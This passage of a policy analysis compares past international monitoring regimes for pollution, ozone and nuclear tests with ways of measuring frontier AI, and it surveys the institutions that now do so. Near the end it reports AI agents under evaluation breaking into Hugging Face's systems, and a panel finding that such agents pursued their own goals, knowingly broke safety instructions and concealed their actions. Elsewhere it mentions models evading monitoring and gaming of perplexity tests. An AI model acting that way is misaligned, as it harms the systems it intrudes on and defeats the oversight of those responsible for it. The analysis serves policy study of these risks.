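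Scientists proposed several explanations for the ozone hole, including chlorine from CFCs, ozone-poor air rising from below, and nitrogen compounds formed during a peak in solar activity. An American expedition in 1986 found unusual chlorine compounds over Antarctica, which supported the chlorine explanation but did not settle the matter. The best test came in August and September 1987, when research aircraft flew into the hole and measured low ozone just where a reactive form of chlorine was high.

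Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while those flights were still going on. The team announced its first results two weeks later. The negotiators therefore agreed to halve CFC use by 1999 without knowing whether CFCs had caused the hole. They did have thirteen years of work on the chemistry, measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air, and an international assessment of the likely damage.

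The protocol also provided for regular scientific assessments and let governments tighten the limits in response. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. A fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. These steps were easier because only a small number of companies made CFCs, and those companies were increasingly confident that they could sell replacements.

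Monitoring had more effect once there was a limit to compare the measurements with. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Stations in the same part of the world had been recording sulphur from China for two decades, but no treaty set a limit on it.

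### The cases compared

The table covers five conditions that might plausibly decide whether measurement leads to limits. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Rivals inside | Secure joint funding | Observation without the emitter's consent | Affordable remedies | Forum ready to negotiate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMEP, from 1977 | Yes | Only from 1988 | Partly: deposition, but not its source | Yes, for most | Yes | Binding cuts from 1985 |
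| EANET, from 1998 | Yes | No, voluntary | Partly, as in Europe | Yes, judging by China's cuts | No | No binding cuts |
| Malé Declaration, from 1998 | Yes | No, one donor until 2013 | Partly, with few stations | Uncertain in poorer countries | No | No binding cuts |
| NAPAP, 1980–1990 | No, one country | Yes, but national | Partly: the government could order reports | Yes | Yes, but deadlocked until 1989 | Binding national limits in 1990 |
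| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Yes | No, each country paid its own way | Yes, for all but small tests | Cheap, but at a military price | Only from 1994 | Treaty signed in 1996, not in force |
| Ozone, 1985–1987 | Yes | No joint body, but steady national funding | Yes, for gases in the air | Yes, increasingly | Yes | Binding cuts from 1987 |

Including rival states does not distinguish the successes from the failures. India and Pakistan both took part in the Malé meetings, and China and Japan have both taken part in EANET's for a quarter of a century. Secure joint funding does not distinguish them either, since Europe's funding protocol came into force in January 1988, four months after the first sulphur protocol, and the ozone negotiators had no joint measurement programme to fund. Funding seems to matter more for keeping measurements going, as South Asian countries found when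 their donor left.

Being able to observe a country's emissions without its consent helps in reaching binding limits, but it doesn't explain why Europe agreed to them and East Asia did not, since EANET's stations can detect foreign sulphur about as well as EMEP's could. Affordable remedies look closer to a requirement, because they were available for every binding limit in the table. They are not enough on their own, though, because China's sulphur cuts suggest that East Asia had them too.

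Having a forum ready to negotiate is the condition that best fits the results. Limits followed where governments had one, and neither Asian network had one. SEI's account of the Malé Declaration suggests this is because an approaching negotiation gives governments a use for the data. But governments tend to create or unblock such a forum when they already want an agreement, so the forum may be a sign of political will and have little effect of its own.

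Six cases are too few to settle this, since five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and the table contains at most six of them. The cases are also not independent, because EANET and the Malé Declaration both copied EMEP, and Sweden helped start EMEP, the Malé Declaration and the Group of Scientific Experts. The table omits monitoring programmes that collapsed early and left no literature. The pattern also depends on whether the test ban treaty, which is not in force after 30 years, counts as a failure. If it does, one of the four cases with a forum failed as well.

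## What could a joint body measure about AI?

EMEP's founders had an easy choice of what to measure, because sulphur was causing the damage and chemists everywhere used the same units. A joint body for AI would have to choose among several quantities, mainly computing power, model capabilities, the amount of AI research done by AI, incidents, and the strength of safeguards. Outsiders can already gather data on some of these, but only developers have data on the rest.

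### Outsiders can count compute

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates computing capacity in two ways, neither of which needs anyone's permission. The first uses the revenue that chip companies publish. Epoch divides this revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the performance of each type. If a company earns $10 billion from a chip that analysts think costs $25,000, the estimate is 400,000 chips. If the true price is $30,000, the company sold only about 333,000, so an error in the price causes an error in the count.

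The second way is to study the buildings. Epoch uses satellite images of large data centres, along with building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside gives a rough idea of how much power the site can draw, which limits how many chips it can run.

Neither method shows how the chips are being used. A cluster might be training a new model, answering customers' questions or sitting half idle. To learn how much compute a particular training run used, a joint body would need records from the developer or from the company that rents out the machines. Smuggled chips also appear in the sales total under the wrong country.

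Compute is a better guide to who could train a frontier model than to how dangerous the model would be, because developers keep getting more out of the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

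### Time horizons measure capability in hours of human work

METR's best-known capability measure is the length of the tasks a model can do. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, time skilled people doing them, and then run models on the same tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

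Suppose a model completes 90% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the eight-hour tasks and 10% of the 64-hour tasks. Its time horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, though it may need only minutes to do such a task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or less than fourfold growth in a year.

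The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so an error this large would misplace a model on the trend by only a few months.

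It is less clear what a doubling of the time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

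The tasks may also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because the companies use different methods from METR, but the difference in methods is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 27-hour figure therefore probably overstates the length of job that a government could hand over to AI.

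### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR warned in the full title of its November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the test can no longer show how good it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from early 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

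New long tasks are expensive because people must be paid to complete them so that they can be timed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily exceed a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. EMEP's shared budget of about $2 million a year would pay for few such sets. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks of that length will be too short to upper bound AI capabilities within a year.

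Much important work also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models with automatic rewards. A joint body that measured only checkable tasks would be measuring AI where it is improving fastest.

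Anyone with a paid account can test a public model, so the developer's consent is rarely a problem unless the model is unreleased. Staff time limits testing even when a model is public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models late and skips others. If a result arrives 3.6 months late, the time horizon it gives for the frontier is half the current one.

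### Do different testers get the same score?

Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model, so testers need an agreed method of elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. The most detailed agreed guidance is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

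When eliciting a model's abilities, a careless tester will underestimate them, and one who keeps adjusting the instructions until the model does well on particular questions will overestimate them. The Measurement Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap. With 100 questions, a tester might use 4 to explore the model's behaviour, 72 to adjust the instructions and settings, and the other 24 only once, for the final score.

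The guidance asks testers to score every model in the same way but does not always require the same instructions, because instructions that confuse a model are no use for finding out the best it can do. Testers should instead record what they did, including how many attempts they allowed, how long the model could reason and whether its safeguards were on. They should also record which company ran the model, because providers can serve the same model in versions with materially different abilities. EMEP made a similar compromise when it let laboratories keep their own equipment and compared the results.

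The network has also run three joint testing exercises, the closest AI equivalent of EMEP's yearly comparison of laboratories. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second in February 2025, and it examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

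The third and largest joint testing exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's main aim as improving evaluation methods, not ranking models. The organisers kept the models anonymous. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands of the exercise.

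Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people in each country checked those judgements. The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of tests in English, slightly better than in other languages overall, though not in every category. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one agent and 35 per cent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best results were about 99 per cent.

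The automated judges were a large source of error. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient. If human reviewers would pass 40 agents out of 100, a judge that disagreed in 23 cases, always on the lenient side, would pass 63. Two institutes could therefore report very different levels of safety for the same agent on the same tasks if one used an automated judge and the other used human reviewers.

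In the cybersecurity strand, teams from the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models. They first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Each team then changed different settings, so the differences between their results came mostly from those changes. Making the answers more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

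Faulty test environments mattered more. The models ran into software bugs on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 60 tasks out of 100 and runs into bugs on 40 per cent of those, fixing the bugs could raise its score from 40 to as much as 64. The bugs did not make the tasks impossible, so the true effect was probably smaller.

Earlier exercises concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The July results suggest that the size of the impact depends on the change, and that testers have to check this again for each new model. EMEP's chemical centre knew what was in its synthetic samples, but nobody knows a frontier model's true ability in advance, so institutes that agree may all be making the same mistake.

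### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure that does not rely on tasks, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In later training, largely by reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions because the developer rewards good answers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts after the first stage. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then

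$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its average loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

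OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.69 to 2.14. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

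Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Neither essay named an outside body to check the measurements.

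Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the results.

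| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the measured perplexity by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it zero probability, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Finally, Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

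In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among 19 models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the open-model frontier (52 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the cap could at best halve the speed of progress.

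Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code as the test text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 0.5. Both give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2.

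A joint body could solve much of this. Ivanov corrected for differences in how models divide text, and tested every model on material written after its training data ended. The results were much the same on code, web pages and other text. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily build a shared test set. The body might send every developer the same newly written text each quarter. But the developers of closed models would have to run the test themselves or give the body access to models that customers never see. They would also have to accept a commercial disadvantage, because publishing the figures, as Pachocki admits, gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

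### How much of AI research does AI do?

If AI systems take over building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them. AI's contribution to AI research is therefore one of the most useful things to know, but it is hard to quantify. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of it. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of a research team's time and AI removes 90 per cent of that work. The team saves 27 per cent of its time and works about 1.4 times as fast, although it could truthfully report that AI writes 90 per cent of its code.

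METR has used unusual access to Anthropic to try to measure how much AI progress has sped up. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's capability index had become 1.9 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. METR thought that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

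A commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that another pattern also fits the index quite well: a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. EMEP also accepted the Soviet border calculations without seeing all the evidence behind them, but it could at least check them from outside the Soviet Union.

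### Incidents and safeguards

The incident count is the only one of these quantities that records failures and near misses in the world. It depends on how much people use AI, how hard anyone looks for incidents and who is willing to report them. If a company records 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next while use of its models triples, the recorded rate per use has fallen by a third. If the company has also installed better monitoring, the true rate may have fallen further.

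OpenAI has published a report on a breach of its research infrastructure on 19 July, during a set of tests called ExploitGym. Outsiders can learn the details because the company chose to disclose them. A developer that reports nothing may be safe, inattentive or secretive. To compare companies or countries, a joint body would need a common definition of an incident, a duty to report, and figures for how much people use each model.

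Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with something harmful. The simplest measure of their strength is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, but a high score can mislead. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The hours an expert needs to break the safeguard would be a better measure of its strength against a determined attacker, though the result depends on which expert the testers hire and what tricks are known at the time. The network's best-practice document does not cover agents, adversarial tests of safeguards, or tests of how models are inclined to behave.

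### Which measurements are ready?

The table gives a rough judgement on each quantity.

| Quantity | Whose consent | Main source of error | Risk it bears on | Ready for routine joint monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and large data centres | Nobody's | Prices, smuggled chips, hidden sites | Who could train a frontier model | Yes |
| Compute used in one training run | Developer's or cloud company's | False or missing records | As above | Only with access |
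| Test scores of public models | Nobody's, in most cases | Elicitation, marking, bugs | Misuse in the field tested | Yes, with a common protocol |
| Time horizons | Nobody's, for public models | Too few long tasks | AI working without supervision | Yes for the trend, not for single values |
| Perplexity | Developer's, except for open models | Different texts, gaming | Progress in pretraining | After a trial with a shared text |
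| Speed-up of AI research | Developer's | Interval of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 | Loss of human oversight | No, needs research |
| Incidents | Developer's or victim's | Unreported cases | Actual harm | No, needs definitions |
| Strength of safeguards | Usually the developer's | Skill and persistence of the attacker | Misuse | No, needs research |

Most of the measurements a joint body could make today need no consent, which helps when its members distrust one another. But these measurements are also the least directly related to harm. Chips and test scores indicate what somebody might be able to do, while the speed of AI research and the strength of safeguards bear more directly on whether people stay in control.

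General capability has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, whereas one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but they cannot show that one is twice as capable as another. A limit therefore cannot be defined as a 30 per cent cut in capability, as it can for sulphur.

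### Could AI have a critical load?

Air pollution scientists could use the critical load to connect their measurements to harm, because they could compare lakes that had received different amounts of acid and see where the fish had died. Perplexity has no similar link to harm. People know which abilities appeared at a loss of 0.76 because models have reached it, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki also acknowledges an "unknown floor". Even a perfect model could not predict some of any text, and because nobody knows how much, nobody can tell how much further the loss can fall.

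Human uplift studies offer a better candidate. They compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. If 5 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without the model and 20 per cent with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This at least measures harm in a meaningful unit. Researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins for the real procedure, and governments would still have to decide how much uplift to tolerate, as they had to decide how many ecosystems to leave unprotected.

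The tolerable level would also vary from place to place, as critical loads vary between lakes. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals take months to install security updates than to one whose hospitals take days. The tolerable level would rise as a country's defences improved.

Pachocki's proposal implies a different kind of threshold, where the safe level of capability depends on how well people can monitor the model. Kaplan likewise wants to track models' ability to evade monitoring, along with their overall capability and their effect on the speed of AI research. Such a threshold may be the closest counterpart to a critical load for the risk of losing control, since it compares a pressure with the capacity to withstand it. But it requires measuring how well monitoring works as well as how capable the model is, and developers have not yet agreed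 on the "concrete milestone" that would permit the next step.

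## How much shared measurement of AI already exists?

As of December 2026, no institution regularly measures AI by agreed methods with both the United States and China taking part. Two international expert groups review the evidence on AI's risks. Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union share methods through the Measurement Network, which does not include China. The United States and China have begun a bilateral dialogue, and China is setting up an organisation that the United States has not joined.

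### Two groups of experts review the evidence

The older group began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there backed a shared review of research on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of the report's advisory panel, and the British government provides the secretariat.

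The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026. China backed it, but the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to. The American refusal probably had little effect on the contents, because the report draws on published research, much of it American. It matters more for diplomacy, because American negotiators can now disown the findings.

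The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel by resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and gave it a wider subject, which includes AI's opportunities as well as its risks but excludes military uses. The panel's 40 members, who include American and Chinese scientists, serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States and Paraguay against.

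The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. Four months later it published its *Preliminary Report*, which warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. UN staff, including some from its telecommunications and education agencies, provide administrative support, but the UN has no right to review or approve the panel's findings.

The report went to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the meeting. The EU called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank help building their own AI capacity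 first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore wanted access to AI more urgently than measurements of its dangers.

The Dialogue is also only weakly connected to any negotiation. Its participants discuss AI governance but don't negotiate limits, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel was meant to inform the Dialogue but could outlast it, since the panel has a three-year remit.

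According to Tanner and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report and the panel's report both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before they release a system. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio chairs the group behind one report and co-chairs the group behind the other, and both groups draw on much of the same research.

### How independent is the UN panel?

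The UN Scientific Panel on AI reports every year and doesn't need government approval. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each round of reports, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the AI panel and nominating experts, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

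The richer countries got most of what they wanted, and the panel is faster as a result. But governments find it harder to dispute the science once they have approved a summary of it. EMEP's governments accepted its matrices as a basis for talks, but no government has done the same with the AI panel's findings.

There was broad agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The founding resolution left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Stricter membership rules would not make the panel fully independent, because it would still depend on companies for most of the data about frontier models.

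Another criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or people. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording hides the developers who choose a system's purpose, and that policymakers will copy the omission. Salvaggio traces the omission partly to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect.

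The same report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, so the panel has not overlooked developers altogether. The definition would be a bigger problem for monitoring. A body that keeps a long-term record has to decide which systems to include, and "perceive, learn and act" could describe both a frontier model and a robot vacuum cleaner.

### A rapid assessment of one incident

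In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. About two months later, on 21 September, the panel published its first thematic brief, which covered the incident. The brief was the panel's first test of how quickly international experts could assess a new danger.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to. The panel concluded that all three were present together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more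 concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring either.

Two months is very fast for a UN body. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that the best models could do would have grown by about half in those two months. It would grow about sevenfold in the ten months between the panel's first report and the Dialogue that its next report will inform. Short briefs are therefore more useful than annual reports for tracking the frontier, although they receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released this brief as an advance, unedited version.

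The panel also relies on what companies and outside investigators disclose, so speed cannot make up for missing data. Bengio said the incident was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals", but a detailed study of one case cannot show how often agents behave like this or whether it is becoming more common. Measuring that would require regular counts of incidents from several developers.

### The Measurement Network tests models without China

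The Measurement Network is the only one of these institutions that produces measurements. It dates from November 2024, and its ten members are the government testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Most of the network's output is guidance. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. They published their first full best-practice document when they met again in Seoul in July 2026. Next they plan to agree on methods for testing agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's three joint testing exercises produced data, but each used different tasks, so the results cannot show a trend.

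Access to unreleased models depends on national arrangements. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements do not give the other nine members access of their own.

Even CAISI's position is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access before a release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and requires them only to consult CAISI's parent agency. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's testing or run alongside it. If the two stay separate, the most sensitive American results may go to agencies outside the network.

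Members also have to decide how much to tell one another. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Two institutes could then compare scores without exchanging the questions. This resembles the Soviet border calculations, but Norway could measure the sulphur that landed on its own soil, and an outside institute would have a harder time checking a score on secret questions.

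Each member pays for its own laboratory, as EMEP's countries do. No agreement like the 1984 protocol obliges them to fund shared work, and any government could cut its institute's budget or leave. Money and staff are already so limited that the French institute has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its new name doesn't include "safety", and the change can be interpreted in two ways.

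On the pessimistic reading, the other members dropped the word "safety" to suit Washington. The Trump administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The announcement does not mention preventing a catastrophe.

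On a favourable reading, the new name describes the work better. Governments disagree about how safe AI has to be, but their technicians can still agree on how to run a test. EMEP likewise measured sulphur for years while its members argued over whether the damage justified cutting emissions. A technical name may also have helped keep the United States in the network when it was about to vote against the UN panel.

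The network's record since then favours the second reading, because both of its agreed guidance documents appeared after the change. But the July guidance omits the tests most relevant to safety, such as tests of safeguards. The stated American aim of countering authoritarian influence is a bigger obstacle to joint monitoring than the name, because inviting China into a network the United States uses for that purpose would be awkward.

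### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The first session took place in New York in September, as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and vice-premier He Lifeng as the leads. Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

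The two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the American term. Berkowitz adds that neither side had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notification would contain.

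Without a shared threshold, silence on the channel could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that one government does not think an incident worth reporting. Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have been unreliable. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the plan also lacks a role for private companies, which would usually learn of an incident first.

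Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing was more hopeful. Sun thinks the channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. EMEP's early years support this view, because its member governments cooperated for a decade without much trust.

The statements promised another exchange no later than November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have been the closest they had come to joint work on measurement.

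Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military AI, and neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods or a separate session of the dialogue.

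The main reported result was therefore a principle about weapons, which the two leaders agreed on without any shared measurements. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the principle will work. The UN panel cannot assess whether it works, because military AI is outside the panel's mandate.

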